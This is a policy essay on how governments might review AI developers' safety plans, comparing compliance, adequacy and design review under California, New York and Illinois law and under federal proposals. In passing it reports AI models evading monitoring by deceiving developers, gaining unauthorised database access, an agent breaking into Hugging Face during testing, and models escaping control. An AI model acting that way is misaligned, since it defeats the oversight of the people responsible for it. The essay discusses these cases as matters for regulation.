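# Government review of AI developers' safety plans: checking compliance or judging whether the design is safe

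## Safety plans and the three questions a reviewer can ask

A safety plan is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. These risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or slipping out of its developer's control. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, each write their own plan, under titles such as "frontier AI framework", "safety framework" or "preparedness framework".

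Developers began writing these plans voluntarily. Several laws now require them and penalise a developer that breaks its own plan. People still disagree about whether a public body should also judge if the plan is good enough and if the system built under it is safe.

### What a plan contains

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published several editions of a survey of these documents. The December 2025 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers twelve plans, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

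A plan normally names the risks it covers. The most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Some developers add large-scale manipulation or models that copy themselves across servers. Some plans are outliers, such as Cohere's, which lists malware and discriminatory outputs.

Nine of the twelve plans define capability thresholds for the risks they name. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

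Tests then place a model above or below the line, and the result depends heavily on how the developer runs them. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test made up of them, even though users may later find a phrasing that gets around the training. Developers therefore try to draw out everything the model can do, a practice called elicitation. They may test a version that does not refuse, train it further on the task, or give it tools such as web search. METR warns that tests without this effort can significantly underestimate a model's abilities. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. Plans also include a testing schedule. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold.

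Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, from theft. Others limit what users can get out of the model, through trained refusals, output filters and monitoring for abuse. Nine of the plans contain conditions for halting release, and eight for halting development, if the safeguards fall short.

Finally, a plan identifies who decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

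A recent case shows how the parts work together. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. OpenAI's plan calls for safeguards during development at the Critical level, even if the company doesn't intend to release the model. Later that month, a significant number of Astra-related research jobs were still on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

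### From voluntary promise to legal duty

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first plan went into trial use that September. In December, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a "living document" on how it would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. The company wrote that it was becoming more careful as its systems came closer to AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

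Politics also played a part. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank study, notes that in 2023 OpenAI was publicly calling for powerful models to be licensed, while governments were gathering in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. By writing its own plan, a company could show care and build trust while keeping control of its decisions. CSIS interprets the industry's preference for light, flexible frameworks in much the same way.

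At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to evaluate their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. Only three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already published detailed plans, according to the first edition of METR's survey (2024). Four more companies have since made the same promise.

Legislators then began writing safety plans into bills. California's first attempt, S.B. 1047, included a power to shut models down and duties on the companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a less demanding bill, S.B. 53, which requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety plan. New York and Illinois have enacted related laws, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes similar measures for its signatories. CSIS compared nine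 such texts and found that all of them call for developers to have a safety plan, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. The American bills that passed mirrored existing company practice, while the more demanding ones failed.

Developers now write their safety plans with these laws in mind. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. According to OpenAI (2026), the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. By August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023.

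### Three questions, three yardsticks

The simplest question a reviewer can ask about a safety plan is whether the developer followed it. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, which examines whether the plan, and the way the company carries it out, is good enough for the risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes nearly the same distinction in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Its "compliance assurance" is measured against the developer's published plan, and its "adequacy assurance" against minimum federal standards that ARI wants the government to write.

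Neither review determines whether a particular system is safe. A developer can follow a sound plan and still build a model with a flaw that nobody foresaw. In a design review, the reviewer judges the system itself, together with its safeguards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* lists ensuring that specific systems are safe as a separate task from verifying compliance. Adequacy review and design review both require a judgement about safety, and the term "substantive review" covers both.

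| | Compliance review | Adequacy review | Design review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer follow its plan? | Is the plan good enough? | Is this system, with its safeguards, safe enough to train, use or release? |
| Yardstick | The developer's own plan | A standard the developer did not write | An acceptable level of risk for this system and this use |
| Evidence needed | Test records, internal reports, staff interviews, logs and code | The plan, the reasons behind its thresholds, repeat tests with better methods, current safety research | Tests of the model, attacks on its safeguards, security checks, the developer's argument that the system is safe |
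| Usual timing | After the act, often yearly | When the developer files or revises the plan, then on a fixed cycle | Before training, internal use or release |
| Possible consequence | A fine, an order to put the breach right, or a delay until the developer complies | An order to strengthen the plan, or a halt while the dispute lasts | Refusal, conditions on use, a halt or a recall |

Legislation does not always separate the three questions. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines an "assessment" as a review of the adequacy of a developer's plan, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation of the risks it detects. A reviewer using that definition would judge the plan and, in part, its results.

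A developer that finds its plan inconvenient can rewrite it, and a compliance reviewer must then measure against the new version. ARI objects to this, and the federal standards it proposes could rise from one cycle to the next but never fall. A design reviewer has no settled standard to apply. METR's March 2025 edition of the survey notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, adds that developers' plans typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, in contrast to practice in aviation and nuclear power.

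Compliance review is easy for some clauses. xAI will release a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and anyone with the test records can check that. Other clauses give a reviewer nothing to check. Homewood and colleagues quote a line from Anthropic's 2025 plan under which the company "may also solicit external expert input", which it would satisfy whether or not it asked any experts. OpenAI promises to deploy a model at the High level only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. It is hard to see how a reviewer could check that promise without judging whether the safeguards work, which is most of a design review.

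A precise clause may still be weak. xAI's release rule for honesty requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie. A compliance reviewer could confirm the rate in an afternoon but would have no reason to ask why the limit is one half.

### One invented model under all three reviews

In an invented example, a developer's plan requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a test of hazardous biology skills. The developer's new model scores 42% and is released with only the ordinary safeguards.

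The compliance reviewer asks for the records. She confirms that the developer ran the test named in the plan on the model it released, before releasing it, and she checks the marking. The result of 42 is below the plan's threshold of 50, so the plan required nothing more and she passes the developer.

The adequacy reviewer asks why the line is at 50%. The developer may have evidence that people working with a weaker model still fail at some decisive step, or someone may have picked a round number. He then checks the plan's testing rules. The model answered 42 of the 100 questions correctly, but it refused many others, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. He repeats the test on a version trained not to refuse, and it gets 15 more right. Giving it search and laboratory software adds another 11, for a score of 68%. The developer still followed its plan, which didn't require these methods.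 The remedy is to fix the plan by rewriting the testing rules and making the developer justify the line. Under the new rules, this model would have needed the extra safeguards.

The design reviewer asks whether the safeguards would prevent the harm, which she can't determine from either score. The system might be acceptable even at 68% if the ordinary safeguards hold up against skilled and persistent attackers and the weights are secure against theft. But it might be unsafe at a score well under the threshold if the safeguards give way after a few hours and the 42 questions the model can answer happen to include the step at which most amateurs fail. So she attacks the safeguards, works out which steps of a real weapons project the model would shorten, and examines the developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended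 use.

The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. If the developer had skipped the test, it would have broken its plan even if the model knew no biology.

### Timing is a separate choice

The timings in the table are customary, and a regulator could choose others. Homewood and colleagues describe compliance reviews that take place at irregular times, at fixed intervals or in response to an event. They also consider letting a bad finding delay certain actions until the company complies. In the invented case, a compliance reviewer could have examined the 42% result the day before release and held the model back if the records were missing. Her check would have been early but still shallow, because she would have accepted the 50% threshold without questioning it.

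Deep reviews can come after a model's release or have no link to a release at all. METR published its outside review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March 2026, when the model was already on release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, looking for the risk that these agents might act against their developers' intentions. Developers often use models internally well before releasing them, and ARI argues that models in internal use have already reached dangerous thresholds by the time of release. A reviewer who waits for the launch would miss this period of internal use.

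Some developers already carry out early and deep reviews of their own models. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. The company held back GPT‑6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. OpenAI's own staff conduct the reviews, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them.

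A late finding can still lead to action if the law provides a remedy. ARI would let senior federal officials recall a model already in service if it threatens severe harm. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it.

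## The case for holding developers to their own plans

California, New York and Illinois have chosen compliance review. Their laws hold a large developer to its safety plan but let the developer decide how demanding the plan should be. Supporters call this "trust but verify". The state trusts the developer to design its own precautions, then checks whether the developer is telling the truth about them.

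The idea reached Californian law through a working group that Governor Newsom set up after he vetoed S.B. 1047. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, set out principles without endorsing any bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law three months later, and its opening findings call those principles sound. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advised California on putting the law into practice. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so they are closer to one argument made twice than to two independent endorsements. Among the Carnegie authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services,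 which receives developers' filings under the law.

### Why leave the design to the developer

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues give developers' expertise as the reason for letting companies design their own risk management. If California wanted to write its own rule for testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, for example, the drafters would need to know which elicitation methods work on current models, how refusals distort test scores, and which steps of a weapons project amateurs fail at. Many of the people who know these things work for the developers.

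Bommasani and colleagues add that the science of evaluating AI is still immature. A detailed state standard written today might therefore turn a guess into law. But developers' own thresholds depend on the same science, so its immaturity is a better reason to avoid rigid rules than to trust the companies.

Fixed rules also age quickly. S.B. 53 contains few of them, and the legislature expected even those to need review. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the state's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update that definition and two others. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make rules on the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the final bill left changes to the legislature. A developer can change its plan much faster because it needs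 nobody's permission, though it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. If California had written OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework into a statute, it would have needed a new bill to keep up with the company's 2026 rewrite.

Lawmakers also have to decide when to act. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see disclosure as a way out because it can begin at once and produces the information lawmakers will need to write later rules.

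S.B. 53 creates several sources of such information. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. Employees who work on these risks can take concerns to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them. From 2027, state officials must report each year on the incidents and the employees' disclosures.

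Developers may file few incident reports. Under S.B. 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. If such a break-in injured nobody and involved no deception of the developer, the company would probably not have to report it. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The Carnegie paper itself lists better information on serious incidents among the things California still needs.

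### Two theories of regulation

Legal scholars had studied rules of this kind long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) sorted regulation by the stage at which the government steps in. The government can prescribe an action, such as fitting a certain filter to a chimney. It can limit a result, such as the amount of smoke that comes out. Or it can require the company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and carry it out. They called this last approach management-based regulation, and food safety was one of their main examples. They argued that it suits industries where companies differ too much for one prescribed method and officials cannot easily measure the result.

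Frontier AI meets both conditions. Developers use different models, safeguards and ways of releasing their products. A regulator also cannot measure a company's safety by counting its catastrophes, since a clean record may only mean that a rare event hasn't happened yet. But the theory does not determine how closely the government should examine the plan. A management-based law may or may not require the regulator to approve it.

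In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a scheme called enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes rules for its own operations and submits them to the regulator for approval. If the rules are too lax, the regulator sends them back. The company's compliance staff then do most of the daily policing, while the state audits their work and can punish violations of the approved rules. Much as in California, the attraction is that a company's own rules fit its business better than general ones, and it can adapt them sooner. Ayres and Braithwaite also recognised that companies might write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law. The approval step gives an official a chance to catch this before the rules take effect.

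The three state laws provide for public enforcement but not public approval, so the argument for enforced self-regulation only partly supports them. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that one drawback was the work of approving so many separate sets of rules. That burden looks smaller for frontier AI, since METR's December 2025 survey covered only twelve plans, though judging each one would take real expertise.

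### What the three laws require

The three laws share most of their wording. All of them require a "large frontier developer" to write a plan. This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about their new models, but they don't have to write a plan.

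The plan must cover ten topics. Four concern the model: the capability thresholds and how the developer tests for them, the safeguards it applies based on the results, the review of those safeguards before release or extensive internal use, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Three concern the company: its security for model weights, its response to incidents and its internal governance. The developer must also explain how it draws on recognised standards, uses outside assessors and keeps the plan up to date.

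California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. None of the three legislatures set a level for the thresholds, a strength for the safeguards or a minimum amount of outside testing.

| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the plan | The public, on the developer's website | The public and a new state office | The public and a yearly auditor |
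| Can an official reject it as inadequate? | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, of compliance |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for breaking the plan | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the plan and the audit |

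California law doesn't require any official to read the plan. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and receives the summaries on internal use, but the developer only has to put the plan on its website. The Attorney General can sue a developer that publishes no compliant plan or breaks the one it has. In the ten topics, "adequacy" refers to the developer's own review of its safeguards. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That is a fair description of the law as written.

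### Can New York's new office judge adequacy?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then replaced most of its text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described it as harmonising directly with California's law, but it adds a supervisor, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the plans companies submit.

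The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives DIGIT no power to approve a developer's plan, reject it or order the developer to strengthen it, even if the office reviews the plan's adequacy. DIGIT may make rules to implement the Act. It may also consider further reporting and publication requirements, and the Act mentions sending plans to the office as an example.

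A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, but the Act doesn't make registration depend on the quality of the developer's safety plan. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, and DIGIT can ask for more information on the form.

DIGIT can find a plan poor, but it can't order the developer to change it. It can publish its general concerns in the annual report it must produce from 2028, and recommend changes to the law. It can also require more disclosure.

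The words "in detail" leave a little room for interpretation. DIGIT might write a rule on how much detail a plan needs, and the Attorney General might then sue a developer for non-compliance if its plan is too vague. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Such a rule would help against vague plans, but it would not stop a developer from setting a threshold far too high and describing it in full detail.

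### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois went furthest on verification by mandating independent safety audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires them. The Illinois bill had the backing of AI companies and passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, as Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* reports. Bommasani and colleagues described bills under discussion in both New York and Illinois in 2025 that involved yearly third-party audits. A new proposal known as RAISE Act 2.0 would bring such audits to New York, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

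Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. It gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer may keep the material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

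The auditor then reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's section on safety plans, which includes the duty to follow its own plan. The report must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for the plan have real authority. The auditor may recommend improvements only to how the company ensures compliance. Under these terms, the auditor would pass the hypothetical developer whose model scored 42% against a threshold of 50%, and would have no duty to ask how the developer chose that threshold.

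Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. A developer faces a fine for skipping the audit, but faces one for failing it only if the Attorney General sues over the underlying breach.

Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, but it does not require a safety plan or an audit until 2028. The first Illinois audits will therefore come at least two years after California's law took effect.

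### The White House accord

A voluntary agreement covers some of the same ground at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing (2026). If an auditor finds that a signatory has violated its commitments, no official can fine the company under the accord. The accord mainly adds to the state laws by extending outside auditing to companies that California and New York leave unaudited.

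### Why a vaguer plan can be cheaper

The state laws let the Attorney General seek a fine when a developer breaks a promise in its plan, but not for making a weak promise. Each additional promise therefore adds legal risk, which a company can reduce by promising less.

Suppose two developers do identical safety work. The first makes 20 precise promises, such as having outside experts attack the safeguards for at least two weeks before every release. The second makes only five of these promises and replaces the other 15 with statements of intent, such as seeking outside views where appropriate. Suppose also that a company has a one in ten chance of breaking any given precise promise in a year, that the Attorney General discovers and proves half of all breaches, and that a court imposes California's maximum fine of $1 million each time. Each precise promise then costs 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million,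 or $50,000 a year, in expected fines. The first developer can expect to pay $1 million a year and the second $250,000, so the second saves $750,000 a year through vaguer wording alone.

Better enforcement increases the saving. The next table keeps the one in ten chance of a breach but changes the other assumptions. In the second row, a yearly audit is assumed to raise the share of breaches that are proven to nine in ten. In the third row, breaches are assumed to last 30 days each and to incur the daily fines in RAISE Act 2.0, which PYMNTS puts at up to $1 million for a first violation.

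| | 20 precise promises | 5 precise promises | Saved by being vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine, half of breaches proven | $1 million | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| $1 million fine, nine in ten proven | $1.8 million | $450,000 | $1.35 million |
| 30 days of daily fines, half proven | $30 million | $7.5 million | $22.5 million |

Fines under the present laws are tiny for the companies concerned. A $750,000 fine is 0.15% of $500 million, the revenue above which a developer must write a plan. Fines this small give a company little reason to weaken its plan to avoid them, but also little reason to keep an expensive promise, so a legislature may well want to raise them. If it does so without also setting a standard for what the plan must promise, writing a vague plan becomes more profitable for developers.

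It is harder to establish whether developers think this way. The National Law Review advises them that public commitments should match their actual testing and release practices, and that someone should be responsible for each commitment and keep the evidence. A company can follow this sensible advice either by improving its practices or by reducing its commitments.

OpenAI also uses a separate document, alongside its Preparedness Framework, to meet legal requirements. This may be a sign that it worries about fines and wants to keep its voluntary promises apart from its legal ones, but it may simply be because Californian and European rules require particular contents. The separation might not protect OpenAI anyway. S.B. 53 defines a plan broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so a court could decide that both documents qualify.

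### How far the replies go

Defenders of the state laws can point to the ten required topics. The Attorney General can seek a fine for a noncompliant plan, so a developer takes a legal risk if it publishes an empty plan or leaves out internal use or the security of its weights. However, the laws set hardly any minimum for what a plan must promise on each topic. A developer that promises to consult outside assessors "where appropriate" has covered that topic, because it has described its approach to using them. New York's demand for detail raises the minimum somewhat, but how far will depend on DIGIT's rules and the courts.

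Publicity may do more than fines. Bommasani and colleagues expect transparency to improve accountability, competition and public trust. Customers, employees and journalists can compare one company's plan with another's, and a developer that deletes a promise must publish its reasons. For a company that sells itself as careful, the embarrassment could easily do more harm than a $1 million fine. But publicity works only if readers can recognise a weak clause and the company cares what they think. xAI's lenient rule on dishonesty remains in its plan even though the plan is public. Developers can also redact their plans to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, which could remove the details an outside expert would most want to see.

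Liability gives companies another reason to write a serious plan. If a model causes harm and the victims sue for negligence, a vague plan may help them show that the developer took too little care. The state laws leave such claims open because their duties add to those under other laws, but New York and Illinois give private individuals no right to sue over a breach of the new laws themselves. However, breaking a precise promise may help the victims' case even more than having a vague plan, so a cautious lawyer could still recommend vagueness. Negligence claims also normally come after the harm, when the company may not be able to pay for it. The laws define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a disaster could be many times that size.

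All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their plans. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The ban makes it risky for a developer to publish a weak plan and call its precautions rigorous, or to boast about safety work it doesn't do, including in a blog post or an interview. But it doesn't require the developer to do that work, and a developer can comply by promising little and claiming little.

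Under S.B. 53, employees responsible for a developer's safety risks may tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the developer has broken no rule. The Attorney General could then learn that a developer is following a dangerously weak plan to the letter, but S.B. 53 provides no penalty for that.

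## The case for a government judgement on whether the design is safe

People who want stronger review base their case on that gap in S.B. 53. They want a public body to judge whether the plan is good enough, and some want it to judge the model as well. California may be moving in this direction. On 18 November 2026, less than a year after S.B. 53 took effect, Governor Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline safety standards and could order a dangerous model shut down, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

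### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

No safeguard makes a powerful model perfectly safe, so somebody has to decide how much danger is tolerable in return for the benefits. At present the developer decides, and it also earns the revenue from a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, objects to this in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), arguing that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

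Developers assured MPs on a House of Commons select committee that they would not release unsafe models. The committee also heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. What counts as unsafe therefore depends on the company making the promise.

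There is also an economic argument, because a developer can cause far more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a developer can earn $5 billion by releasing a model now, and its customers would gain another $3 billion. The release also carries a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost $500 billion, and the developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm to society is 2% of $500 billion, or $10 billion, which exceeds the combined gain of $8 billion. But the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $2 billion against a gain of $5 billion. It could calculate this honestly and still release a model that leaves society worse off. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". Lawsuits can't solve it, because a court can't collect money the company doesn't have.

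Some of the executives making these decisions think the danger is large. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). He was talking about AI in general, not any single release. Still, a member of the public could fairly ask why the heads of a few companies should accept that risk on everyone's behalf.

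Officials also have skewed incentives. The public will blame an official who approves a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice what they lost when she rejects a safe one. Critics of drug regulators have made this complaint for decades. The example also depends on the 2% figure, which nobody knows how to measure for a real model, so a public reviewer would have to guess too. The case for letting her decide is that she doesn't profit from a low guess and that voters can hold her superiors to account.

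### A federal standard for an adequate plan

ARI has published one of the most detailed American schemes. It would cover any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The state laws use a revenue threshold of $500 million instead of a threshold for training costs. A well-funded start-up with nothing yet to sell would therefore come under ARI's rules but would not have to write a plan under the state laws.

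Each plan would have to address five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- the automation of AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, including large influence operations
- autonomy, which includes misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and loss of control

Congress would write these five into law. The regulator could add to the list but could not remove anything from it.

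For each risk, the developer would have to explain how it tests for the danger and why those tests are sufficient. It would also have to define its thresholds by model behaviour or test results, and state when it would notify federal authorities. The duty to justify the tests would have caught the hypothetical developer whose model scored 42%, because that developer would have had to explain why a test that counted refusals as wrong answers was sufficient.

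ARI considers compliance assurance, which checks whether the developer follows its plan, a technical finding because the examiner works from a fixed, published text. The government could eventually let licensed private verifiers do much of this work. Adequacy assurance, which checks the plan against the federal minimum, also informs what the next set of standards should require. ARI would never delegate it, since a private firm making that judgement would be helping to shape public policy. ARI expects the government to run short of examiners as the number of developers grows, but it sees this as a problem of the volume of work rather than competence, which contracting out the routine checks would relieve.

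Checking compliance with a vague promise, such as OpenAI's to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, requires judging safety. Minimum standards would help if they forced developers to replace such phrases with measurable commitments. Until they did, much of the judgement that ARI wants to keep with the government could pass to private parties.

At first, government staff would do all of this work. One kind of team would test the models and could discover that a model had crossed a threshold and the developer had done nothing about it. Another would continuously inspect the developer's practices and could find that the developer had never run the test for that threshold. The Federal Reserve similarly keeps standing teams on the largest American banks.

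### A floor that cannot fall

The regulator would update the minimum standards on a fixed schedule, using developers' published commitments, government analysis, independent research and the examiners' findings. ARI would allow the regulator to relax a technical rule if safety science improved, as long as the public's margin of safety did not shrink. For example, if a standard required two weeks of attacks by human experts and an automated tool later found more flaws in a day, the regulator could drop the two-week rule.

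To apply this principle, the regulator needs to compare one margin of safety with another, which is difficult when developers' plans contain no explicit numerical limits on risk. A cautious regulator might keep every old rule because it couldn't prove that dropping one was harmless. ARI does provide a way to end bad rules, since the whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

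The rising minimum standard also affects what developers choose to reveal. If one company demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator may require it of everyone in the next cycle. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Factory managers in planned economies hid their spare capacity because a good year led to a higher quota, and a developer might keep a costly safeguard quiet for the same reason. A rich developer might instead show it off, knowing that its rivals would struggle to pay for it.

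Critics worry that strict review could entrench the largest companies. OpenAI has called for mandatory safety rules and independent assessments, and TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points to an element of self-interest, since a company with billions to spend can afford expensive testing much more easily. Suppose meeting the federal standards costs $20 million a year. That is 20% of the training budget of a company at ARI's $100 million threshold, but only 0.2% for one that spends $10 billion. The threshold protects most start-ups, but one that grows past it would take on all the duties at once. Phasing in the duties would make the change more gradual, but some companies whose models are already powerful would then face lighter review.

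A fixed cycle could also be too slow if AI systems take over much of the research, because new abilities could arrive faster than the regulator can revise its standards. ARI would therefore make developers file confidential reports on how far they have automated their own research, every quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change. The reports would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work, the share of the AI's output that a human examines, and whether the developer's supervisors can still assess that output properly given its volume and speed.

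### The 72-hour order

ARI's emergency order would let senior officials recall a released model, halt a model's development, internal use or release, or order particular safeguards if a danger emerges that the standards did not anticipate. If the government asks a court for an extension before the order's 72 hours run out, the halt would continue while the court hears the case on a fast schedule, but it would end if the court did not rule within a set period. To win the extension, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the developer could appeal.

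Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress under which only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This would protect companies from a rash official, but a model that is already copying itself to outside servers might finish before the hearing. Under ARI's order, the risk would instead fall on companies, which could lose three days of business over a false alarm.

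Other American proposals would give officials similar powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed involving federal courts if the government wants to block a model.

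The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in began during OpenAI's internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it, whereas ARI's order would cover models in internal use.

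### What an adequate plan leaves open

A developer can pass ARI's adequacy test and still build an unsafe model. In the invented case, better testing rules would have triggered the extra safeguards. But if the model scored 42% however anyone tested it, and could still help with the step where most amateurs fail, neither kind of assurance would give an examiner grounds to object.

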